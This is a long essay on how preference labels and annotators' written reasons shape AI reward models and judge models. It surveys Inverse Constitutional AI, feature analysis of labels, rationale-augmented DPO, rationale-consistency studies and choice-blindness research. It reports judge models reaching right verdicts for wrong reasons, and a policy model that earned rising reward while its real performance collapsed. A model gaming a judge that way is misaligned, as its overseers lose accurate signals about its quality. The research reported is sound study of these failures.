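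The same thing can happen when a court asks a jury for a special verdict. Iuliano imagines six jurors in a contract case who decide by majority vote. The plaintiff must prove five things, including a valid offer and a breach. One juror accepts all five, and each of the others rejects a different one. The jury therefore votes 5–1 for the plaintiff on every question, although five of the six jurors think the plaintiff should lose. The plaintiff would lose on a general verdict, but on a special verdict the judge has to enter judgment for the plaintiff based on the five findings.

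A real jury in Pennsylvania split in a similar way in *Fritz v. Wright*, a case about a fall on the defendant's property. State law required ten of the twelve jurors to agree. Ten jurors found that the plaintiff's own carelessness had not been a substantial cause of the injury, and a different group of ten agreed on damages of $51,300. Because the groups differed, at most nine jurors supported both findings. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that the same ten did not have to agree on every question. Iuliano would prefer juries to give a general verdict as well as answer the written questions, which would reveal such conflicts. The dilemma could not arise if all the jurors had to agree on every question.

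For the medical question, a developer who counts the bare labels trains the model to prefer B. If developers instead ask about accuracy and safety separately, take the majority answer to each and apply the annotators' own rule, they train it to prefer A. Bare labels don't show this conflict, and rationales can show it only if the developer keeps each annotator's reasons with that annotator's choice. The two annotators who chose B still had no shared reason, since one thought A was unsafe and the other thought it was inaccurate.

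The better choice depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying the developer's rule, the developer may reasonably take the majority view on each question and apply the rule to the results. If they are speaking for a public, choosing A is harder to justify when two out of three voted against it.

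## Can the standards behind a set of labels be recovered afterwards?

Developers could collect bare labels now, since they are cheap, and look for the reasons later. Thousands of labels may show a pattern that a single label cannot. If the annotators who chose the aspirin answer also choose quick relief over caution in hundreds of other pairs, regardless of which answer has the kinder tone, a preference for relief explains their choices better than a preference for kindness. A language model can now read every pair in a dataset and propose rules, a job Holmes gave to experienced judges.

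Different standards can produce the same labels, though. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares preference labels with scores from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The scores determine which answer wins, but you can't tell from the winner which criteria each answer met. The aspirin answer could win because it met two criteria and the doctor answer met one, or because it met one and the doctor answer met none. Any method for recovering standards has to guess the criteria and check the guesses against more labels.

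### From labels to a list of principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this. Their method starts with the labels and searches for a short list of principles from which a judge model could reproduce them. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of answers with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair separately.
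2. The program converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar embeddings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most of the duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either votes for one of the answers or reports that the principle is not relevant.
5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that do not help to predict the labels. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

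Suppose the principle "choose the answer that offers something to do at once" is relevant to 200 of 1,000 pairs. If it agrees with 130 labels and contradicts 70, its score is 60. To test the whole list, a judge model uses the principles to predict the choice in each pair without access to the labels, half of which it would match by guessing.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on 30 pairs they had built from three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The recovered lists often came close to these rules. They then reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels. Without a list, a judge model agreed with only 34% of the reversed labels. With a list recovered from half of the data, it agreed with 61% of the labels in the other half, so the list added information about the reversed labels that the model did not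 already have.

The test is much less informative when the labels match what the judge model already prefers. On the original AlpacaEval labels, the judge did about as well without a list as with one. High agreement in such a case doesn't show that the list explains the labels.

### Labels made from rules and labels made by people

The method works far better when a short list of rules produced the labels. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, took rejected answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data, had a language model rewrite each one to follow one of five known principles, and treated the rewrite as the chosen answer. Inverse Constitutional AI reproduced 92% of the held-out labels, and an improved version reproduced 94%. On real harmlessness labels, both reproduced about 61%. A list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats over dogs, reproduced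 56.6% of the same labels, so the recovered principles added only about four percentage points. Van Woerkom and colleagues saw a similar contrast between their records of real behaviour and the same records relabelled by a short rule.

Standards are hard to recover partly because a language model looking at one pair may propose a principle that fits few others. Henneking and Beger found one such principle, "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. Like a court's reason that names every fact of the case, it helps decide almost no new cases. Real labels are also hard to explain. Henneking and Beger note that the answers in the harmlessness data often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which one the annotator chose.

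Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried to improve the principles by showing a language model examples where each one succeeded and where it failed, and asking for a better version. This produced rules with exceptions, such as one that favours specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". However, across three datasets and six language models, the revised rules raised average accuracy on new labels only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

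Two different lists of principles can also fit the same labels about equally well. Clifford and colleagues used two language models to recover principles from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many backgrounds about values and controversial topics. One list favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and paid attention to relationships. The other favoured answers that invited the user to elaborate, avoided repetition and gave practical advice about cash flow. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels. The researchers chose this pair because the scores were so close, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. But a developer with only the labels would have no good reason to adopt one list over the other, and the two could lead to different choices in new cases.

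A list also doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. If one principle favours short answers and another favours naming the symptoms that call for a doctor, the judge model has to decide which matters more in an answer about a headache. Clifford and colleagues argue that a judge can fill such gaps with its own background preferences, and different judges can fill them differently. Some of the accuracy then comes from the judge model rather than the written principles.

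The same problem complicates the most impressive result for recovery. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model propose criteria for each preference pair, check whether a judge using them would pick the preferred answer, and revise them if it did not. A program then selected a small, varied set of these criteria. The resulting rubric was derived from only 70 preference pairs. A judge model using it scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a test of how well models recognise the better answer. A reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%.

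That is a large reduction in data. But the judge model scored about 74.4% without a rubric, so the rubric added 6.5 points to what the model could already do. An outsider can read the rubric, but most of the judge's ability to recognize good answers is still in its weights, the numbers set during training.

Revising criteria until they fit a label can also produce a sensible explanation for a careless mistake. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) collects several competing rationales for each comparison from a debate between personas played by a language model. This gives a wider range of possible reasons, but the annotator supplied none of them.

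### Starting from the differences between answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues first look for the ways paired answers tend to differ, then check which differences correlate with the labels, rather than beginning by asking a language model to explain each choice.

The researchers convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each list with a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which four are active in a pair on average. The researchers use a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. They then use another model to apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the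 results correlate with the feature's strength.

The labels come in at the last step. For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z measures how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The constant α allows for a general tendency to choose A. If β is positive, annotators tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, even after the formula allows for length. The researchers also convert the result into a change in the answer's chance of winning.

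They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results from four of the datasets. LMArena is a public website where users choose between two models' answers, HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Community Alignment is a more recent collection of conversations about values.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning |
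|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

A developer who combined LMArena with HH-RLHF would be training on conflicting preferences about harmful requests. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 Inverse Constitutional AI principles. None of those 50 principles captured the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

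The researchers compared the features with an ordinary reward model to see how much of the available pattern the features captured. They measured AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which answer A won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

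This share varied from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. A few simple descriptions did not capture the rest of what the reward model had learned from HH-RLHF. Even the best reward model predicted only 68.7% of new labels on the largest dataset, so some of the errors in Clifford and colleagues' reconstructions may be noise that no list of principles could explain.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations as a further check. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The method did not use the explanations, so this is good evidence that it finds things annotators notice. But the test ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked what the feature described, so an explanation praising a discussion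 of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

### What the features can miss

The features correlate with the annotators' choices, but Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any feature caused them. The sustainability result, for example, may not mean that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. In one of the pairs the researchers read, a user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the rejected answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand to be eco-friendly. The annotators probably objected because the answer strayed from the question.

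A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to score responses lower for discussing sustainability, even when the user asks about it. A developer therefore has reason to worry about a feature that correlates with the labels, even if no annotator had it in mind. Turning that correlation into a written standard, "avoid discussing sustainability", would make the mistake worse, because later annotators might follow the standard deliberately.

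Labels also show preferences only about things that differ between the paired answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the topic. The Community Alignment answers came from one model prompted for four responses with "diverse values", and these answers differed more in content. Annotators with identical views would therefore have produced different patterns of labels in the two datasets.

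If both answers about a headache always name the symptoms that call for a doctor, even a large number of labels can't show that annotators want them named. A model's paired answers are least likely to differ on the standards it already follows reliably. A list recovered from the labels could therefore leave out the most widely shared standards, and nothing in writing would preserve them in a new model trained from that list.

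### Starting from annotators' reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of guessing an annotator's reasons with the nonsense prompt "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the model said it didn't speak "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer response, the model said it didn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asked for more context. The annotator preferred the longer response.

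The annotator wrote that both responses were polite but that the short one seemed "a little snarky", and that asking for English was dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail. The two explanations would lead to different choices between a short, friendly answer and a long, condescending one.

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from written rationales. A language model restates each rationale as a general principle. The program groups similar principles, a language model summarises the most central ones in each group, and the program scores each summary by how well it predicts the original labels. The method also uses statements that PRISM participants made, before talking to any model, about the principles they thought AI should follow. Five of the final constitution's ten principles come from the rationales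 and five from these statements.

The researchers showed 51 people this constitution and another that Inverse Constitutional AI had produced from the same preference labels without the rationales. About 80% preferred the first, with 41 choosing it for their own use and 40 for governing AI in the United States.

The two constitutions differed in more than the use of reasons, so this result supports collecting reasons less strongly than it seems to. The one from Inverse Constitutional AI was almost entirely about style and helpfulness, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The grounded one also included principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. All 70 of the participants' explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements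 of values but 0.7% of the rationales, so the statements may account for much of the result. A third constitution, built from rationales alone, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Another 50 participants rated principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists. They were no more likely to agree with the grounded principles or to think them suitable for governing AI, and they rated the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI slightly higher for fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. That is plausible, since a list that never mentions honesty may look inadequate even if every principle on it is sensible. But the survey gives little evidence that rationales lead to better individual principles.

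The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution and read its answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37% of the other model's. The statements of values could explain this difference too.

Recovering the standards involves some guesswork even with rationales. A language model determines how broadly to apply "asking for English was dismissive", and Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may still explain the same data equally well. People may also misreport their own reasons. But a developer who has the rationale can at least reject "give more detail" as an explanation for the flurk label.

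### A regularity or a standard?

Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of choosing a numbered list agreed with 73% of the AlpacaEval labels to which it was relevant. The principle fairly describes a regularity in what the annotators did, which can help predict choices, but people use a standard to criticise choices, including their own. An annotator who chose a plain paragraph would hardly think they had made a mistake, and a colleague would have no reason to correct them. Both would see a mistake if the annotator had chosen an answer with a dangerous dose of aspirin.

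Methods that score a principle by how well it predicts labels cannot make this distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel makes a related one, separating the preferences people reveal in their choices from their ideal preferences, interests and values. A preference for numbered lists may be only a revealed preference.

A regularity can also describe a group without describing everyone in it. Community Alignment annotators mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them tended to prefer paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues warn against reading too much into principles recovered for demographic groups, because several explanations may fit the same choices and someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice. They add that no one can claim that a constitution reconstructs anyone's true reasoning.

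The LMArena users' dislike of refusals is the clearest case of a regularity that a developer should not adopt. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where this feature was strongest, users usually chose an answer that went along with a sexual or otherwise harmful request. They reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench2, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its performance on other kinds of question stayed about the same.

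The researchers had to find the pattern in the labels before they could correct it. But the standard they applied, that a model should refuse such requests, did not come from the labels. A rule based on the users' preferences would have required the model to comply.

Bell and colleagues call the output of their method a candidate constitution. The people whose views it is meant to represent have never seen the final principles, and its scores are not votes. Bell and colleagues want those people to discuss and ratify a constitution before a developer trains a model on it. Later annotators could then cite a ratified principle and propose an exception when it worked badly. If an old label conflicted with the principle, someone would have to decide whether the label was a mistake or a reason to amend the principle, probably without knowing why the annotator chose it.

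## What changes in training when labels come with written reasons?

A developer who collects a written reason with each label has to guess less about why the annotator made that choice. The reason can help train a better model, and the developer can also keep it for people to read. Experiments have mostly measured the improvement in the model, but standards that later judges can cite depend more on keeping the reasons for people to read.

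### Predicting the reason as well as the choice

A simple method is to make the model predict the rationale as extra text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added this to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start with the probability of the choice and the reason together:

P(A beats B, reason) = P(A beats B) × P(reason, given that A beats B).

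Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss for each example has two parts:

loss = −log sigmoid(β(a − b)) − γ log P(reason, given that A beats B).

Here a is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the chosen answer than it was before this training, and b is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The constant β scales the gap between them, and γ sets the weight on the reason. If γ is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When the reason is included, the model is trained to predict every word of it as well as to get the label's single comparison right.

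The researchers tested the method on Orca, a dataset of paired answers. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. With ordinary DPO, the trained model won about 60% of these comparisons after 9,000 examples. It reached the same rate after only 3,000 examples when the training data included reasons, and eventually passed 66%.

A language model, not the annotators, wrote these reasons after being shown which answer the annotators preferred. In the main experiments, this was the same model that the researchers were training. The reasons therefore contained no new information about why the annotators made their choices.

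Training with reasons did change what the model learned. On Orca, the model trained with reasons wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues noticed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. Orca's chosen answers were already shorter on average than the rejected ones (784 characters against 978), so the reasons may have helped the model learn a pattern that ordinary DPO had missed. They could equally have emphasised a pattern that no annotator cared about.

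The content of the reasons mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled the reasons, attaching each to the wrong pair of answers, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10% of comparisons with that same model.

General reasons, about qualities such as clarity and directness, also worked faster than detailed ones. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons have more in common across examples, so a model can apply what it learns from one to another. This fits Schauer's point that a reason covers more cases than the decision it supports. But the formula only trains the model to explain a choice that someone has already made, and doesn't require the model's later answers to follow the explanation.

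### A dataset with human reasons

The main experiments of 2026 on human-written reasons all use one dataset from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. The researchers kept the three judgements per pair that agreed most, roughly 120,000 in all, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the disputes that a written standard would be most useful for settling.

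The annotators already had written guidelines for ranking answers by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and for leaning towards the shorter answer in a tie. In one example, about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, an answer with the right team but the wrong date and city should beat one with the right date and city but the wrong team. Annotators did not have to say which guideline they were applying. They had to skip requests for medical advice, so the headache question would not appear in the dataset.

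Because the reasons are in writing, the researchers could search them for keywords. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of all the reasons and 62.4% of those for scientific prompts. Words about length or detail appeared in 31.2% overall and 38.0% for code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the figure is higher for code because the guidelines told annotators working on code to check whether it had enough comments. Keyword counts are crude, but it would be much harder to connect a pattern in the judgements to an instruction using labels alone.

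NVIDIA's own reward models did not learn from the reasons. One type learned from how strongly the annotators preferred one answer to another. Another wrote a critique before giving its scores, but the researchers rewarded it for matching the annotators' scores and rankings, regardless of the critique's content.

The reasons also disappear when NVIDIA's training software prepares the data for DPO. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), a function reads the conversation, the two responses and the overall preference, but returns only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It leaves out the reason and the strength of the preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" produce the same record. If the overall preference is a tie, the function uses the first response as both chosen and rejected and logs a warning. The gap in the DPO formula is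 then always zero, so the model learns nothing from the example.

A developer can therefore pay for 120,000 reasons and still train on the labels alone. Writing the reasons may have improved those labels, since *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that having to justify a choice encourages annotators to evaluate the answers more carefully. The reasons also remain in the public dataset, and other researchers have used them.

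### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most of that work trains judge models that write their reasons before giving a verdict. Developers usually reward such a judge when its verdict matches the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that this is a weak test because a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model can seldom guess the answer to a hard mathematics problem. When the judge guesses right, training reinforces whatever reasons it wrote.

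Wang, Liu and colleagues developed a measure of how closely a judge model's reasons match those of human annotators, called rationale consistency. They used GPT-5 to split the human reasons in a sample of HelpSteer3 comparisons into separate points, leaving out vague ones. For each comparison, the judge model listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another model matched each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and scored the match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score for each comparison divided by its number of human points, averaged over all comparisons.

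In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for something called "Tips", telling people to play their game in advance to relieve stress. The human annotators preferred the second response and made four points. The first response left out the name, used hashtags and was too long, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose the second response, but o3 matched three of the four points and o3-mini matched none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emojis and credited the second response for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

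The two models' verdicts were about equally accurate across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored under 40%. Newer models may do better.

A judge can score low even if most of its reasons are true. The annotators' lists had three to seven points, so a judge limited to five reasons could match at most 71% of a seven-point list. A judge might also cite a real flaw that the annotators missed. Scoring one group of annotators against another group's points would help put the judge's score in context.

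The researchers then trained judges using the product of two scores, one for the reasons and one for the verdict. The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reasons score is higher when the reasons that match the annotators' points come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons that match is 1 out of 1 at the first match and 2 out of 3 at the second, so the reasons score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, it would be (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5.

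The reward has to cover both the reasons and the verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judges began to give verdicts that contradicted their reasons. When they rewarded only the verdict, the reasons got worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline using a different measure. The measure is how often a judge reaches the correct verdict but misses the decisive factor in a reference explanation. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder answer, but because it has bullet points. The table compares judges before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on verdicts and reasons.

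| Measure | Before | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points matched, HelpSteer3 (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human points matched, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 40% | 47% | 29% |

The creative writing test used different annotators and a kind of task that training had not targeted. Rewarding reasons prevented the decline on this test but improved on the untrained judge by only 1.4 points. Most of what the judge had learned about giving human-like reasons did not carry over.

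A judge model that gives wrong reasons for its verdicts can do damage when a developer uses it to train another model. Lai and colleagues compared two judges whose verdicts on HelpSteer3 were about equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1%. The first gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. They then used each judge to train a copy of the same small language model. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards from their judges during training, but only the one trained with the second judge kept improving on independent tests, while the other's performance collapsed. For example, if a judge meant to reward kindness responds to bullet points instead, the model it trains can learn to add bullet points without becoming any kinder.

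Across the judges in this experiment, the share of cases with both a right verdict and a right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the models they trained, while verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the researchers compared only a handful of judges, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied too little (from about 73% to 76%) to predict much. The result is still good evidence that judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects in training.

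### Who decides which reason is right?

Lai and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to write the reference explanations. For datasets that had labels but no reasons, they showed it which answer had won and told it to explain why. If it found no important difference, it had to justify the label by something minor, such as tone. A mistaken label would therefore also get an explanation, and a judge could earn a reward for agreeing with it.

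For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro combined the annotators' comments into one explanation. The researchers instructed it, when annotators disagreed, to side with one who had found an objective error over one who objected to the tone. That rule is sensible and general enough to count as an explicit standard, but it didn't come from the annotators. The instructions also prohibited any mention of separate reviewers, so a later reader can't tell that anyone disagreed, whereas a court's opinion can be published with a dissent.

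Gemini-3-Pro also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the references, so it is unsurprising that it did best. It gave wrong reasons for 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. Human annotators checked 53 cases and mostly agreed with Gemini's matching, but they did not check whether the reference explanations were right.

GPT-5 looks much better on this test than on rationale consistency, although both tests drew on HelpSteer3 comments. Lai and colleagues tested whether a judge found the decisive reason, while Wang, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the annotators' points it found, so a judge can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

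Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid reference explanations altogether. Their method, DECERT, checks whether a judge's reasons support its own verdict:

- *Soundness:* Do the two answers contain the evidence that the judge cites, and do its conclusions follow? A conclusion counts as no more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on.
- *Coverage:* Does the judge discuss the important differences? Another model lists up to six of these without seeing the judge's reasons or verdict.
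- *Decision support:* Are the points that pass the soundness check enough to justify the verdict?

The last check uses fixed weights. For general prompts, correctness and instruction following count for 0.30 each, completeness for 0.25 and clarity for 0.15. Suppose a judge chooses answer A over answer B after showing that A is better on correctness and instruction following, but says nothing about completeness or clarity. DECERT counts both missing criteria in B's favour. The balance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20, which still favours A. If the judge had shown only that A was more correct, the balance would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and its reasons would not be enough to support the verdict.

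The researchers combined the three scores to choose better and worse judgements for training. They used HelpSteer3's labels but not its human reasons. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs, both judgements had the correct verdict and only the quality of the reasons differed, so labels alone couldn't distinguish between them. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised a judge's score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, from 46.7% to 52.9%. The score is the share of questions the judge answered correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

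The full method also reduced the share of reasons whose conclusions did not follow logically, from 21.5% to 3.3%. The judge's score for matching human reasons rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the judge had never seen those reasons in training. This small gain suggests that teaching a judge to argue soundly can bring its reasons a little closer to people's. Sun and colleagues accept that the reasons may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

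DECERT's weights are an explicit standard that anyone can read and dispute, but the researchers used a language model to draw up the criteria, and the annotators' reasons had no influence on them. Even if thousands of annotators explained that clarity should count for more in answers to beginners, clarity's weight would stay at 0.15 until a developer changed it.

### Does a reason carry over to the next case?

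Of these systems, EnGRICH comes closest to carrying reasons from one case to another. Li and colleagues use 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with human comments to train a model to write a short rubric for each new comparison, listing the points a good judgement should cover. They then apply this model to 48,000 comparisons that have labels but no comments, and reward a judge for covering the points as well as for reaching the right verdict. The comments people wrote on some cases therefore affect how the judge learns from others.

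*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier method with a similar aim. The method rewards a judge when the main arguments in its critique overlap with those in a human critique. It also trains a second model to extend this reward to comparisons without a human critique. The second model outputs only a score, so a reader can't see which arguments it has learned from the human critiques.

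EnGRICH writes its rubrics in words, but each rubric applies to one comparison, and the system writes them only during training. The trained judge works without them. Li and colleagues report better results than competing methods on all seven of their tests, so the judge seems to have learned something general from the human comments. But what it learned is stored in its weights, where a later annotator can't cite or amend it.

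None of these systems checks a judge's reasons against those it gave in earlier cases. Suppose a judge prefers the aspirin answer because quick relief matters more than caution for a mild symptom. In the next case, about a sore throat, it prefers the cautious answer because caution matters more than quick relief. The judge can get a full score both times if each verdict and reason matches what the annotators said about that case. Under Horty's reason model, the first decision would bind the second unless the judge could point to a relevant difference.

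Sun and colleagues ran one test that went beyond a single fixed case. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed accordingly. With DECERT, one judge updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. This shows that its reasons respond to the facts, but a judge could pass the test and still apply a different principle to every new question.

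Reasons that are good for training a judge may be too specific to serve as standards. HelpSteer3's annotators had to refer to "@Response 1" and "@Response 2", and Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the concrete points and removed the generic ones. "Response A exceeds 100 characters" is easy to check, but like the Spanish juries' explanations, it records a finding without stating the standard behind it.

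A useful rationale would need to include both the finding and the standard, as in "Response A exceeds 100 characters, and an answer should respect a limit the user sets." A later annotator could then apply the standard to another request, or argue for an exception when a slightly longer answer is much better. This would require the developer to keep the rationale where annotators can find it and decide how much weight they should give it.

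## Are the reasons that annotators and models give the real ones?

An annotator who explains a choice by writing "an answer should respect a limit the user sets" may have picked the answer for its friendly tone, or because it was on the right of the screen. People often choose quickly and explain themselves only when asked. If they make up their explanations afterwards, a developer who collects 120,000 of them learns little about why the annotators made their choices. This is the main objection to collecting rationales, and almost fifty years of psychology research supports it.

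### Choices that people could not explain

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

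In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating and said this made them like him less. But his accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of him had affected how they saw these features. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes an answer's tone may come to find the answer unclear and give that as the reason for their preference.

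People's explanations may reflect what they expect to matter. In one study, students read a passage from a novel with or without its description of a messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, although removing it made no detectable difference. Students who read the passage without the description predicted much the same effect. Such reports are poor evidence of what caused a reaction, but they show what people think ought to move a reader, which is closer to a standard.

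Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual sceptical reading of the stockings study, arguing that introspection concerns the process of deciding, not its causes. On this view, a shopper could accurately report what went through their mind without knowing why the pair on the right appealed to them. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but a developer still couldn't learn from such a report what caused an annotator's choice.

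Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. When they missed a swap, they described the rejected face with as much confidence, detail and emotion as a face they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons for their original choice, and one person praised the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

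The researchers called this effect choice blindness. It extends beyond faces. *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) reports that supermarket shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between two jams or two teas.

### Two hundred swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on annotators. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had to justify ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of the ten, that page showed only the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

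Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. The justifications for undetected swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing. Wu then used language models to identify which answer each justification described.

| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
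| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
| The answer the participant had rejected | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that connected the name with the planet Venus, but the next page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this answer for being "specific and accurate".

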